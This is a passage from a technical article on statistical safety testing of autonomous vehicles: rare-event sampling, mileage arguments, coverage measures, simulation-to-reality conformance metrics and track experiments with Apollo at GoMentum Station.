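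A sampler that almost never draws dry roads is harder to detect. Suppose the road is wet in 99.9% of draws and the gap is drawn as before. A batch of 1,000 runs then contains one dry run on average, and that run has a 1% chance of ending in a collision. About 99 batches in 100 therefore give an estimate near 5.3%. In the other one, a single dry-road collision with a weight of 800 pushes the estimate to about 85%. The average over many batches is correct, but almost every batch gives an estimate that is too low. The calculated error is also too small, because the runs in such a batch look consistent with one another. Some testers guard against this by mixing the distributions. If they draw a tenth of the test cases from the original program, for example, no weight can exceed 10.

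Long simulations with many random choices cause the same problem. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) writes the probability of a run as the probability of its starting scene multiplied by the probability of the other drivers' actions at each time step, so the weight is also a product. If the sampler changes the drivers' behaviour so that the ratio is 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the run's weight is about 14,000, but if the ratio is 0.9, the weight is about 0.00003, so a few runs would dominate the estimate.

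*Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by having simulated drivers behave naturally except at a few moments, when a learned model makes a dangerous manoeuvre more likely. At all other moments, the ratio is exactly 1. If the only change in a run is to make a cut-in 100 times as likely at one moment, and the cut-in happens, the run has a weight of 0.01.

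The 2026 study by Liu and others at the University of Michigan applied this approach to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. The study first simulated natural traffic at the university's Mcity test site, which has roundabouts, six sets of traffic lights and a stretch of main road. The simulated human drivers sometimes failed to notice one of the six nearest vehicles. They crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records. The two rates agree partly because the method adjusts the frequency of such errors to fit crash statistics.

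The team then made dangerous events more frequent and ran about 3,500 laps, which took 936 hours on cloud servers. The estimated rate for Autoware was 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. This excludes crashes that perception errors would cause, because the system received exact object positions. A car that crashes every 330 miles would soon crash in ordinary simulated traffic too. Making dangerous events more frequent would help far more with a car that crashes as rarely as people do, about once in 333,000 miles, but badly chosen weights would also distort that estimate the most.

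### Very rare failures

With plain random sampling, the standard error of an estimated failure rate, as a fraction of the true rate p, is √((1 − p) / (n · p)) after n runs. Reducing it to 10% takes about 100/p runs. For a failure that occurs once in a million test cases, that is 100 million runs, or 95 years of computing on one machine at 30 seconds per run.

*Subset simulation* estimates a very small probability as a product of larger ones. In the braking example, 22.8% of test cases leave less than 5 m of clearance, and 26.8% of those end in a collision. Multiplying the two gives a collision probability of 6.1%. For a one-in-a-million failure, a tester could choose six successively lower clearance limits, so that a tenth of all cases fall below the first and a tenth of each remaining group fall below the next, and estimate each fraction from 1,000 runs.

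The difficulty is drawing test cases from the later groups without starting from scratch each time. The method takes the runs that got below the last limit, changes them slightly, and keeps a changed version only if it is still below the limit. It also accepts changes at rates that preserve the program's original probabilities, unlike a search that only seeks the lowest score. If all these runs were independent, 6,000 of them would give a standard error of about 23%, and plain sampling would need more than 18 million runs to match that. In practice, changed runs resemble the runs they came from, so the error is larger, and the tester should repeat the whole procedure to measure it.

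A related method, *splitting*, copies a simulation when it comes close to failure and continues each copy with different random behaviour. This requires a simulator that can save and restore its complete state, including that of the driving software.

Both methods depend on a robustness score that falls gradually as runs approach a failure. In the earlier example, the neural network misses the traffic cones only for one narrow range of car colours, and intermediate limits don't bring the runs closer to that range. The method that uses these limits could therefore estimate a tiny failure rate without ever finding the fault. Importance sampling can miss it too, unless someone already suspects the colour.

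### The mileage argument

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure formula to road miles. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous vehicles do no worse, a fleet would have to drive

n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years. To measure a fatality rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would have to record about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. Google's cars had driven 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before releasing their vehicles, at least for deaths and injuries.

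Waymo, the successor to Google's project, had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March 2026 (Waymo, 2026). It reported a total of 271.3 million by the end of June, so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. In late October, the chief executive of its parent company said the total had passed 300 million (观点新媒体, *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里*, 2026).

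The fleet has driven a distance that seemed out of reach ten years ago, but mostly while it was already carrying passengers, so the argument about testing before release still holds. Passing 275 million miles also doesn't settle the fatality question by itself, because the calculation requires that nobody died and that the cars' failure rate stayed constant, while the software kept changing.

More frequent outcomes give clearer results. Waymo's figures through June imply three crashes with a serious or fatal injury, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance on similar streets. An exact interval for three events in 271.3 million miles runs from 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles, far below the human benchmark of 0.21. For crashes with any reported injury, the rate is 0.67 per million miles for Waymo and 3.77 for human drivers. The human injury benchmark involves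 some judgement because Waymo has to correct for the many crashes that go unreported. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an independent analysis by IIHS, the US insurers' road safety institute, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles.

Kalra and Paddock's argument still applies fully to smaller fleets. Tesla said in December 2026 that its robotaxis had covered 10 million autonomous miles, although Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it is unclear whether this includes supervised driving. Even if all those miles were driverless and free of deaths, they would only put an upper bound of 30 deaths per 100 million miles on the fatality rate, which is 27 times the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used.

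In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list objects that this reasoning ignores everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would put a vehicle on the road without some confidence in it, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds. Suppose an engineer thinks a car causes either 0.1 or 2 deaths per 100 million miles. Driving 50 million miles without a death would raise the probability she gives the lower rate from 90% to 96%, or from 50% to only 72%. The contributor accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove this way, because the result depends so heavily on the initial confidence.

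### Coverage measures

A failure rate measures how often tests fail, whereas a *coverage measure* is the share of possibilities the tests have reached. For ordinary software, it might be the share of program statements that ran at least once during testing. For driving scenarios, a simple version divides each feature's range into buckets and counts the combinations of buckets that contain a test case.

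The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of features. The traffic-cone scenario, with 13 numerical features and ten buckets per feature, has ten trillion. *Pairwise coverage* requires only that every combination of buckets for any two features appear in some test. There are 7,800 such pairs and each run covers 78, so a few hundred well-chosen runs could be enough. ScenicRules uses a similar idea to select its 200 ordinary scenarios. But pairwise coverage would probably miss the colour fault, which occurs only when all three colour components lie in particular 5% ranges. Even a test with all three components in the right buckets would have only a one-in-eight chance of hitting it.

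The Michigan researchers use a measure intended to derive a confidence level from how much of a scenario the tests cover. They assume that a car that passes one test case will very probably pass others in a neighbourhood around it, and that this neighbourhood is smaller for harder cases. The tester adds cases until the neighbourhoods cover enough of the scenario. For the scenario of a car cutting in, Liu and colleagues took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and rated each combination of distance and relative speed by how hard the ego vehicle would have to brake. They excluded trivial and impossible cases and drew 36 test cases from the rest, sampling more densely where the risk was high. Autoware passed all 36, so by this measure it is competent to handle cut-ins at a 95% confidence level.

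Thirty-six randomly sampled tests without a failure would only bound the failure rate below 8%. The rest of the confidence comes from the assumption about neighbouring cases, which in the cut-in example is that there are no failures near a passed test. Another result from the same study gives a reason to doubt this assumption. In a small roundabout, Autoware got stuck while replanning its path around a car that was edging in, but only when the two vehicles were in a specific relative position. The developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it. A test with the other car slightly further back could have passed and, under the assumption, certified the failing case as well.

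A coverage measure, like the search itself, leaves out anything that nobody listed as a feature. The choice of scenarios is limited in the same way. Liu and colleagues selected 14 competencies that span the crash types behind 63.3% of reported crashes in their county, which leaves out more than a third of crashes. Coverage also usually ignores how often each combination occurs, so the last 1% of combinations might never occur in traffic or might include common conditions, such as wet November evenings.

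### Sifakis's objection

Joseph Sifakis, who shared the 2007 Turing Award for work on automated verification, thinks the lack of a coverage criterion undermines the industry's safety claims. In an interview with 肖 (2026), published in October as *对话图灵奖得主希发基思*, he rejected as technical evidence an unnamed American company's claim to have simulated 10 to 11 billion miles without an accident. He argued that simulated miles mean nothing unless the company relates them to real miles and states the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration. More fundamentally, he said, engineers need a criterion that shows their tests have covered all possible dangerous situations. Such criteria exist for traditional software but not for autonomous vehicles, and he sees no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe without one. Sifakis is chief scientific adviser to the AI centre of Caocao, a Chinese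 ride-hailing company that is developing robotaxis, and he favours China's system of rules and compliance tests over America's reliance on figures that manufacturers publish themselves.

Random sampling offers a partial reply. The bound from 1,000 draws without a failure holds whether the possible failures form one large group or a thousand tiny ones, and nobody has to list the failures first. The draws must follow the exposure distribution, which is close to Sifakis's own demand that simulated miles be tied to real ones. If ten billion miles met that condition in a faithful simulator and no accidents occurred, the accident rate would be bounded below 0.03 per 100 million miles, a small fraction of the human rate for fatalities alone.

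That result is too good to believe, and it supports Sifakis on the particular claim. Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million real miles, many of which other drivers may have caused. At that rate, ten billion realistic miles would include about 6,700 injury crashes. A simulation with none must either have much less dangerous traffic than a real city or exclude crashes attributed to other road users. An outsider can't tell which without knowing the test conditions.

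Real mileage is a better answer to Sifakis's general claim. Waymo's crash record doesn't depend on a simulator or a coverage criterion, and it is scientific evidence that the company's cars have had fewer serious crashes than human drivers on the same streets. It is weaker evidence about a new city or new software, where an account of what the tests covered would help. Sifakis suggests dividing driving into about 15 manoeuvres, verifying each one and then verifying their combinations, which he expects to be harder. Fifteen manoeuvres give 225 ordered pairs and 3,375 sequences of three, without counting variations in speed or distance. A tester could use a complete list of these sequences to find untested ones, such as an unprotected left turn straight after a roundabout. But treating one successful left turn there as evidence about the next would still require assuming that similar cases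 turn out alike.

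## Conformance between simulated and real behaviour

A failure rate from simulation is informative about the road only if the real vehicle behaves much like the simulated one. *Conformance* is a precise measure of this similarity. A simulated and a real trace conform with bound e if they are at most e apart when both vehicles receive the same inputs, such as starting positions, road surface and the movements of other road users. *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric* (Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu, 2015) defines the distance between two whole systems as the largest distance between their traces over all possible inputs.

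Checking the real vehicle directly against the specification is not enough. Many test cases are too dangerous to drive, and Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014) point out in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* that much of a complex system's behaviour is left unspecified. For example, a simulated car that brakes smoothly and a real one that brakes in jerks may both stay 2 m from every pedestrian, even though the simulation does not reproduce the real car's braking.

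### Four measures of distance

Suppose a car travelling at 12 m/s brakes at 8 m/s², and the real car starts braking half a second later than the simulated one.

| Time (s) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated speed (m/s) | 12 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Real speed (m/s) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The *largest pointwise difference* compares the two speeds at each moment and takes the largest gap, here 4 m/s. It is simple and strict, but small delays can produce large differences. As *Weak Convergence of Probability Measures* (2020) notes, two signals that jump from 0 to 1 at different times differ by 1 even when the times are very close. A brake light that comes on a millisecond late therefore gets the same value as one that never comes on.

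Abbas and colleagues tolerate differences in both time and value. Two traces are *(τ, ε)-close* if every sample in each trace has a counterpart in the other that is less than τ seconds away and differs in value by less than ε. With τ = 0.6 s, every speed in the table has an exact match half a second earlier or later, so the traces are close for any ε above 0. With τ = 0.4 s, only samples from the same moment can be paired, and ε has to exceed 4 m/s.

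For a given τ, the smallest workable ε is

ε(τ) = max over samples i of (min over samples k less than τ away of |yᵢ − y′ₖ|),

calculated in both directions, with the larger result counting. The formula printed in the paper has "min" and "max" the wrong way round. It would give 0 for these traces whatever the delay, because both cars start at the same steady speed.

The *Skorokhod metric* stretches and compresses the timeline of one trace to fit the other, without changing the order of events. If r(t) is the real time matched to simulated time t, the distance between traces x and y is

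min over r of max( largest |r(t) − t|, largest |x(t) − y(r(t))| ).

In the example, a time shift of s seconds leaves a speed difference of 8 × (0.5 − s) m/s. The larger of the time shift and the speed difference is smallest when the two are equal, which gives a distance of 0.44. This treats one second as equivalent to 1 m/s, which is arbitrary. If a tenth of a second counts as much as 1 m/s, the distance is 2.2.

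*Dynamic time warping*, a method common in speech recognition, also matches samples in order. It matches the first sample with the first and the last with the last, and one sample may match several. It finds the matching with the smallest total difference between matched samples. Its basic form adds no penalty for shifting time, so the total here is 0.

The table compares this pair with two variations on the real trace.

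| Measure | Brakes 0.5 s late | Brakes 1 s late | 0.5 m/s too fast throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest pointwise difference | 4 m/s | 8 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Smallest ε for τ = 0.6 s | 0 | 4 m/s | 0.5 m/s |
| Skorokhod distance (1 s = 1 m/s) | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0.5 |
| Dynamic time warping | 0 | 0 | 3.5 m/s |

Dynamic time warping does not penalise delays, but it accumulates small constant errors, so its result grows with the length of the trace. (τ, ε)-closeness does not account for order. Suppose the simulated car steers 1 degree left and half a second later 1 degree right, while the real car steers right and then left. With τ = 0.6 s, the two traces match perfectly, although the cars might pass an obstacle on opposite sides. Under the Skorokhod metric, the traces still differ by at least 1 degree.

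The choice of signal matters as much as the choice of measure. A car that brakes half a second late at 12 m/s stops 6 m further on, which could kill someone, yet two of the four measures give zero when applied to the speed signals. A tester who cares about the distance to a pedestrian should use that distance as the signal.

### When a simulated pass guarantees a real one

Conformance is useful because a small distance between traces limits the difference in their robustness, the margin by which a trace satisfies a formula. Suppose the traces never differ by more than e at any moment, and no predicate changes by more than the trace does. Then:

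1. The robustness of each predicate differs by at most e between the two runs.
2. "Not" reverses the sign, which leaves the size of the difference unchanged.
3. "And", "or", "always", "eventually" and "until" take minimums and maximums. If every number in a list moves by at most e, so do the smallest and the largest.

The robustness of the whole formula therefore differs by at most e:

|ρ(real) − ρ(simulated)| ≤ e.

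The real run satisfies the formula if the simulated robustness is above e and violates it if the simulated robustness is below −e. Between these values, the simulation doesn't determine whether the real run satisfies the formula.

In the pedestrian braking example, suppose the real clearance is always within 1 m of the simulated one (and the real test uses a soft dummy, so the car can keep moving after an impact). With the pedestrian 20 m ahead on a dry road, the simulated car stops 3.7 m short, so the real car stops at least 2.7 m short. With the pedestrian 17 m ahead, the simulated car stops only 0.7 m short, so the real car might hit the dummy.

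In simulation, 6.1% of the test cases end in a collision. The simulated car overshoots by more than 1 m in 4.7% of cases, and in 9.4% it either stops with less than 1 m to spare or doesn't stop in time. By the same reasoning as before, the real collision rate over these test cases must lie between 4.7% and 9.4%. None of the dry-road collisions is certain to happen with the real car, because the simulated car never overshoots by more than 0.3 m on a dry road.

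A predicate's value can easily change by more than the trace does. If e limits the error in each vehicle's position, the distance between two vehicles can be wrong by up to 2e. If a formula compares the gap with the braking distance v²/(2a), a speed error of 0.5 m/s at 12 m/s changes that distance by 0.9 m for a = 7 m/s². If a predicate can change by up to H times as much as the trace, the simulated robustness has to exceed H × e to guarantee that the real trace also satisfies the formula.

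When timing can shift as well as signal values, a margin in value is not enough to carry a result from one trace to another. Deshmukh and colleagues prove that if one trace satisfies a formula and another is within Skorokhod distance δ of it, the second satisfies a relaxed version of the formula. The relaxed version loosens each predicate according to how much it can change when the signals move by δ, and widens a time window [a, b] on "until" or "eventually" to [a − 2δ, b + 2δ]. The window widens by 2δ on each side because the events that start and end the timed interval can each shift by δ.

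In the half-second example, the simulated car drops below 0.5 m/s within 2 s. With δ = 0.44, the theorem guarantees that the real car drops below about 0.94 m/s within about 2.9 s. It actually takes 2.4 s. To guarantee that the real car meets a 3 s deadline, a tester would have to hold the simulated car to a deadline of about 2.1 s and a correspondingly lower speed threshold.

### Unmeasured inputs, random cars and missed pedestrians

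The transfer result is a piece of arithmetic, and it is hard to argue with. The trouble is in getting e.

The bound must hold for every input to which the tester applies it, but measurements cover only some inputs, so the largest measured distance is only a lower limit on the true maximum. Abbas and colleagues therefore treat conformance testing as falsification. They write (τ, ε)-closeness as a temporal-logic formula over the two outputs and use S-TaLiRo to search for inputs that violate it. Traces that are close for one ε are also close for any larger ε, so a binary search can then find the smallest ε for which S-TaLiRo finds no violation. Deshmukh and colleagues run a similar search with the Skorokhod metric. In one of their case studies, two models that differed only in the numerical method for solving the same equations diverged enough to violate a requirement on settling time.

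Those searches are easy to run when both systems are computer models, as in Abbas and colleagues' running example of an engine's fuel control, but with a real car every step requires a physical test. Falsification adds to the difficulty because it steers the simulation towards unusual situations, where testers are least likely to have real measurements.

Real vehicles also vary from run to run. Tyres warm up, brakes get wet, and the driving software's messages arrive in a different order. Because there is no single real trace to compare with the simulated one, no single number e describes the difference between them. Suppose a car's stopping point varies uniformly over 1 m, and a simulator reproduces that distribution exactly. If a simulated run and a real run are independent, their stopping points will still be more than half a metre apart a quarter of the time.

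*Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar example to argue against comparing probability distributions, since identical distributions can produce traces that are far apart. For estimating a failure rate, though, identical distributions are what a tester wants. *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Bonakdarpour and colleagues, 2020) defines conformance by whether two systems satisfy the same temporal-logic specifications with similar probability. Qin and colleagues object that two systems can pass such a test while behaving completely differently. Their objection is a good reason not to reuse the result for a new specification, but it doesn't affect the failure rate under the original one.

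Perception causes the most serious difficulty. A small change in an image usually doesn't affect a detector, but occasionally it makes the detector miss an object. If the detector picks up a pedestrian one frame (0.1 s) later in reality than in simulation, a car travelling at 12 m/s stops 1.2 m further on; if it misses the pedestrian for a second, the car stops 12 m further on. Keeping simulated images close to real ones therefore doesn't guarantee that the stopping points will be close, so testers have to measure the distance between simulated and real traces with the perception software running.

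### Reachset conformance

One response is to replace the single simulated trace with a set. A *reachset-conformant* model predicts a range of possible outputs at each moment, and that range must contain everything the real system can do:

real reachable set at time k ⊆ model's reachable set at time k, for every k and every input.

If the model's reachable set is wide enough to cover the variation between real runs and never touches the unsafe region, the real system never enters that region either.

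In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) build a reachset-conformant model by adding unknown disturbances to the equations of an ordinary model. They then find the limits on those disturbances that keep the predicted ranges as narrow as possible while still containing every measurement.

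One study tested a set-based model on a test bench with a real car brake. The eight test cases were stops from 100 km/h at different temperatures, with dry, wet or corroded surfaces. A single conventional model fitted to six of the cases had roughly ten times the pressure error of models fitted to each case separately. The set-based model, calibrated on the same six cases, also enclosed the measured behaviour in the other two.

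That is encouraging, but two cases are few. Lützow and colleagues also give a formula for the expected probability that a new test case will stay inside the predicted ranges:

expected coverage ≥ 1 − (number of fitted parameters) / (number of test cases + 1).

With six limits fitted to six test cases, the formula guarantees only 1 − 6/7, or 14%. A guarantee of 95% would need 119 test cases, and 99% would need 599. The formula also assumes that future cases are *exchangeable* with the measured ones, meaning roughly that they come from the same source in no special order. All eight stops used the same brake pressure, so they provide no guarantee for gentle braking. The researchers say useful guarantees would require considerably more tests.

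The model also needed updating after a software change. When the team doubled a setting in the pressure controller, the pressure rose faster between 0.2 and 0.4 s than the old model allowed. They widened the model's limits to include the new measurement without rebuilding it from scratch.

The same paper proves that conformant models of components combine into a conformant model of the whole, whether the components are connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. A carmaker could therefore test brakes and steering separately, though the combined model would have wider ranges. This approach works poorly for perception, because if the model of the detector allows for a missed pedestrian, the car's reachable set will often include a collision, and the analysis can't show that the car is safe.

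Reachable sets also don't record which state at one moment leads to which state at the next. If a car can pass an obstacle on either side, the sets contain both sides at every moment, so they also allow an impossible trajectory that jumps from left to right. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) compares reachset conformance with *trace conformance*, which requires the model to reproduce each real output trace as a whole. Reachset conformance is enough to transfer rules such as "never enter this area" from the model to the real system. Trace conformance also transfers rules about the order of events over time, but it is more demanding.

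With either relation, measurements from a real system can only confirm conformance in the cases measured. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) states that testers can check reachset conformance on samples but can't prove it in general. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a bound on the simulation gap that holds across the entire state space with a stated probability. Extending any such result from measured to unmeasured states requires assuming how quickly the gap can change between them. A detector that suddenly stops detecting a pedestrian is likely to violate that assumption.

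### Statistical conformance

Qin and colleagues give up the absolute bound and ask for one that holds with high probability. Two systems are (ε, δ)-conformant if the distance between their traces is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. To estimate ε they use *conformal prediction*, which needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution:

1. Run both systems on k randomly drawn inputs and measure the distance between each pair of traces.
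2. Sort the k distances from smallest to largest.
3. Take the one at position (k + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

The next pair will be no further apart than this bound with probability at least 1 − δ, because a new distance is equally likely to fall at any position among the old ones. With 19 pairs and δ = 5%, the bound is the largest distance measured.

The transfer result then becomes probabilistic. If the simulated robustness is at least c with probability 95%, and the distance is at most ε with probability 95%, then the real robustness is at least c − ε with probability at least 90%, because the chance that either bound fails is at most 5% + 5% = 10%.

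Qin and colleagues tested the method in CARLA on two learned lane-keeping controllers, each of which drove through a 180-degree left turn 1,000 times. The specification limited the deviation from the lane centre to 2.25. They calculated a distance bound of 1.88 from 700 pairs of runs, with δ = 5%, and 96% of the remaining 300 pairs stayed within it. Both controllers drove in simulation, so the experiment tested the statistics but not how well CARLA matches reality.

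A bound of 1.88 is also too loose to be very useful here. For one controller's pass to carry over to the other, the first would have to stay within 2.25 − 1.88 = 0.37 of the lane centre in nearly all its runs. But the starting deviation was uniform between −1 and 1, so 63% of runs began outside that range. The distance bound was too loose for a simpler vehicle model in the same paper as well. One controller had a margin of at least 0.30 in 95% of runs and the bound was 0.71, so the guaranteed margin for the other was −0.41 and the method could not certify it. Yet that controller met the specification with a margin of at least 0.11 in 95% of runs.

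Even when the bound is tight, the guarantee requires future inputs to come from the same distribution as the calibration pairs, so it doesn't cover test cases from an active sampler that has moved towards failures. It also holds only on average over all conditions. If 5% of the inputs involve rain, the bound could fail in every rainy run and still hold 95% of the time.

To cover all inputs, Qin and colleagues divide them into small regions, calculate a bound for each and take the largest, with an allowance for variation within a region. Their proof seems to have a gap, because it treats a guarantee that holds for each region separately as if it held for all of them at once. With 25 regions, as in their experiment, a joint guarantee of 95% would need a guarantee of about 99.8% for each region. The bound held in at least 99.96% of their test runs, so the practical effect in that experiment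 was small.

The number of real runs is a harder limit. The position in step 3 must not exceed k, so a finite bound requires at least 1/δ − 1 pairs. That is 19 pairs for δ = 5% and 999,999 for δ = one in a million. Statistical conformance can therefore support claims about fairly common failures with a manageable number of track tests, but claims about very rare failures would require impractically many, as in the argument about road mileage.

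### Realistic images and imitated detector errors

Conformance is different from visual realism, though people often judge a simulator by how real its images look. Lambertenghi and colleagues show a camera recording beside a comparable simulation and mark differences in the overall image, the vehicle model, the road markings and the other road users. They add that how these differences affect driving behaviour needs separate investigation. Of the 235 studies they reviewed, only 61 report more than one of the four kinds of measurement they distinguish: perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

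A simulator can produce perfect images and still conform poorly to real behaviour. If it assumes that a car can brake at 5 m/s² on a wet road when the real figure is 4 m/s², the simulated car stops from 12 m/s in 20.4 m and the real one in 24 m. Conversely, a simulator needs no images to test a planner that receives object positions directly.

A *perception error model* replaces the sensors and the detector. It receives the true positions of all objects and returns what the detector would probably have reported, including missed objects and wrong distances. Engineers fit the model to recordings for which they know both the true positions and the detector's output. Running it takes much less computation than rendering images and processing them with a neural network.

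Simulated detection errors need the right pattern as well as the right frequency to produce realistic driving. Detectors do worse with distant, small or partly hidden objects, and their mistakes tend to persist from one frame to the next. Suppose a detector runs at ten frames per second and misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If the model draws each miss independently, the chance of ten misses in a row is one in ten billion, and the simulated car almost always brakes promptly. If the real misses have the same average rate but come in one-second streaks, the car will miss the pedestrian for a full second far more often, and at 12 m/s it will travel 12 m each time before it reacts.

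A perception error model can also reproduce only the dependencies its designers included. A model that includes distance and occlusion but not colour might simulate missed traffic cones at a realistic average rate, but it would never show that the misses happen in front of orange cars.

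## Whether simulated failures recur on real vehicles

The most direct way to find out whether a simulated failure can happen on the road is to stage it with a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) did this in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. They used Scenic and VerifAI to find test cases in simulation, then ran some of them on the track at GoMentum Station, a test site in Concord, California. The driving software was Apollo 3.5, from January 2019, and the simulator was LGSVL, so the results apply to tools that are long out of date.

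### A right turn with a hesitating pedestrian

The team scanned the site with lidar and cameras and built a 3D copy of its streets for the simulator. In the scenario, the ego vehicle turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses its path, stops partway and then walks on. The Scenic program fixed both starting positions and the pedestrian's speed of 1 m/s. It gave three other values uniform distributions: how long the pedestrian waits before setting off (7 to 15 s), how far they walk before stopping (4 to 7 m), and how long they hesitate (1 to 3 s).

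The specification required the centres of the car and the pedestrian to stay more than 2.5 m apart. VerifAI ran 1,294 simulations, and 2% of them violated this rule. The team chose seven test cases for the track from these results. Two were counterexamples (F1 and F2). Three "marginal" cases (M1 to M3) had passed but lay close to counterexamples. The other two (S1 and S2) had passed and had only passing cases around them.

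The track tests used a Lincoln MKZ with lidar and cameras, and a pedestrian dummy on a platform that a motor pulled across the road. The platform could not start by itself at the right moment, so someone started a countdown when the car moved off and triggered the platform by hand. Eight people needed half a day for setup and another half day for about 25 runs.

The table gives the smallest distance in each run minus the required 2.5 m, so a negative number is a violation.

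| Test case | Margin in simulation (m) | Margins on the track (m) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | −0.27 | −0.44 (collision), −0.26, 1.52, 3.69 |
| F2 | −0.59 | −0.06, 0.74, −0.92, −0.26 |
| M1 | 1.55 | 4.70, 5.39 |
| M2 | 2.28 | 0.90, 5.51, 11.88, 5.55, 5.98 |
| M3 | 3.35 | −0.56, 3.86, 3.23 |
| S1 | 2.95 | 0.29, 6.00, 5.35 |
| S2 | 3.45 | 3.86, 6.50 |

Five of the eight runs of the two counterexamples were unsafe (62.5%), and in one of those five the car hit the dummy. Fourteen of the fifteen runs of passing cases were safe (93.3%). The exact 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 24% to 91% for the unsafe rate and 68% to 99.8% for the safe rate. They are probably still too narrow, because repeated runs of the same test case are not independent. The 23 runs cover only seven cases, which the team picked by hand.

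If the simulation results were unrelated to the track results, the six unsafe runs would be split this unevenly less than 1% of the time. The evidence is much weaker when each test case is counted only once. Three of the seven cases were unsafe on the track at least once, and those three included both counterexamples, which would happen by chance one time in seven.

The simulations probably saved track time. If the team had drawn each day's 25 runs at random from the scenario program, only one run every two days would have been a simulated counterexample.

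M3, the one passing case that was unsafe on the track, had a larger simulated margin than S1. The team had classed it as marginal because similar test cases failed, so for M3 those failures were a better sign of risk than the margin. One unsafe run is weak evidence, but checking cases similar to a passing one takes only a few more simulations.

The scores also show the weakness of measuring from centre to centre, because the worst score came from a run without a collision. In the third run of F2, the centres of the car and the dummy came within 1.58 m of each other without contact, because the dummy was beside the car, whose sides are only 0.95 m from its centre. When the car hit the dummy in another run, the centres were 2.06 m apart.

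### Causes of the unsafe runs

The team replayed the track recordings in Apollo's visualization tool to see what the software had detected, predicted and planned. They attributed four of the six unsafe runs to the planner, which kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In another, Apollo wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the collision, the perception software failed to detect the pedestrian dummy for at least a second. The car had braked at first, then repeatedly inched forward while the dummy stood in the road.

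Two track runs of F1 were unsafe, one because of perception and the other because of planning. The same test case can therefore fail in simulation and on a real vehicle because of different faults. Fremont and colleagues report causes only for the track runs, so it is unknown whether the simulated car failed for the same reasons. Fixing only the fault behind the simulated failure of F1 might have left the cause of the real collision in place.

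### Why the guarantee did not transfer

A simulated pass guarantees a real one only if its margin is larger than the distance between the simulated and real traces. To measure that distance, the team took the actual timing from the logs of four track runs and re-simulated each run five times. The average Skorokhod distance, which allows for shifts in time and here counts one second as one metre, was between 5 and 11. The largest simulated margin among the seven chosen cases was 3.45 m, so none of them was guaranteed to pass on the track. At a distance of 10.9, the highest measured, the simulated car would have needed to stay at least 13.4 m from the pedestrian.

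Some of the mismatch came from the simulation. Apollo would not start from the real car's position, so the team shifted the starting point slightly. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not reproduce the effect of a slight uphill slope. Repeated runs of one simulation differed by 1.1 to 3.7 on the same scale, because the behavior of the driving software and its connection to the simulator varied between runs.

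In the five track runs of M2, the smallest distance to the pedestrian dummy ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 m. Any single prediction would be off by at least 5.5 m for one of those runs, so even a better simulator could not have had an error bound below 5.5 m for this test case if it produced only one trace per case. To reduce the error further, the team would first have had to make the track runs more repeatable, for example by triggering the dummy automatically.

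The tests were still useful because choosing good track tests requires only that simulated failures be more likely than simulated passes to fail in reality, which is much less than a guarantee requires. The Skorokhod distance depends on the worst moment of the whole drive, even if the pedestrian is nowhere near the car then. An average over the trajectory, based on dynamic time warping, was only 0.9 to 1.4.

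### Failures that simulation misses

The GoMentum results contain both false alarms and false confidence. Three runs of the counterexamples were safe on the real vehicle, although both counterexamples failed in other runs. M3 had passed in simulation but was unsafe in one run on the real vehicle.

False confidence matters more than it appears from these counts, because nearly all test cases pass in simulation. If the track results held for every test case in the program, 100 track runs would include 1.25 unsafe runs from counterexamples (2% of cases, unsafe in 62.5% of runs) and 6.5 from cases that passed in simulation (98% of cases, unsafe in 6.7% of runs). About five out of six real failures would then come from cases that had passed in simulation.

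The true share is probably lower, since ten of the fifteen runs tested marginal cases. But to show that passing cases fail less often on a real vehicle than the counterexamples do, the team would have to establish that less than about 1.3% of passing-case runs are unsafe. That would take roughly 230 such runs without a failure, or more than nine days on the track.

A smaller vehicle makes such comparisons cheaper. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a model car with a camera and a depth sensor on indoor tracks. They ran the same tests in four ways:

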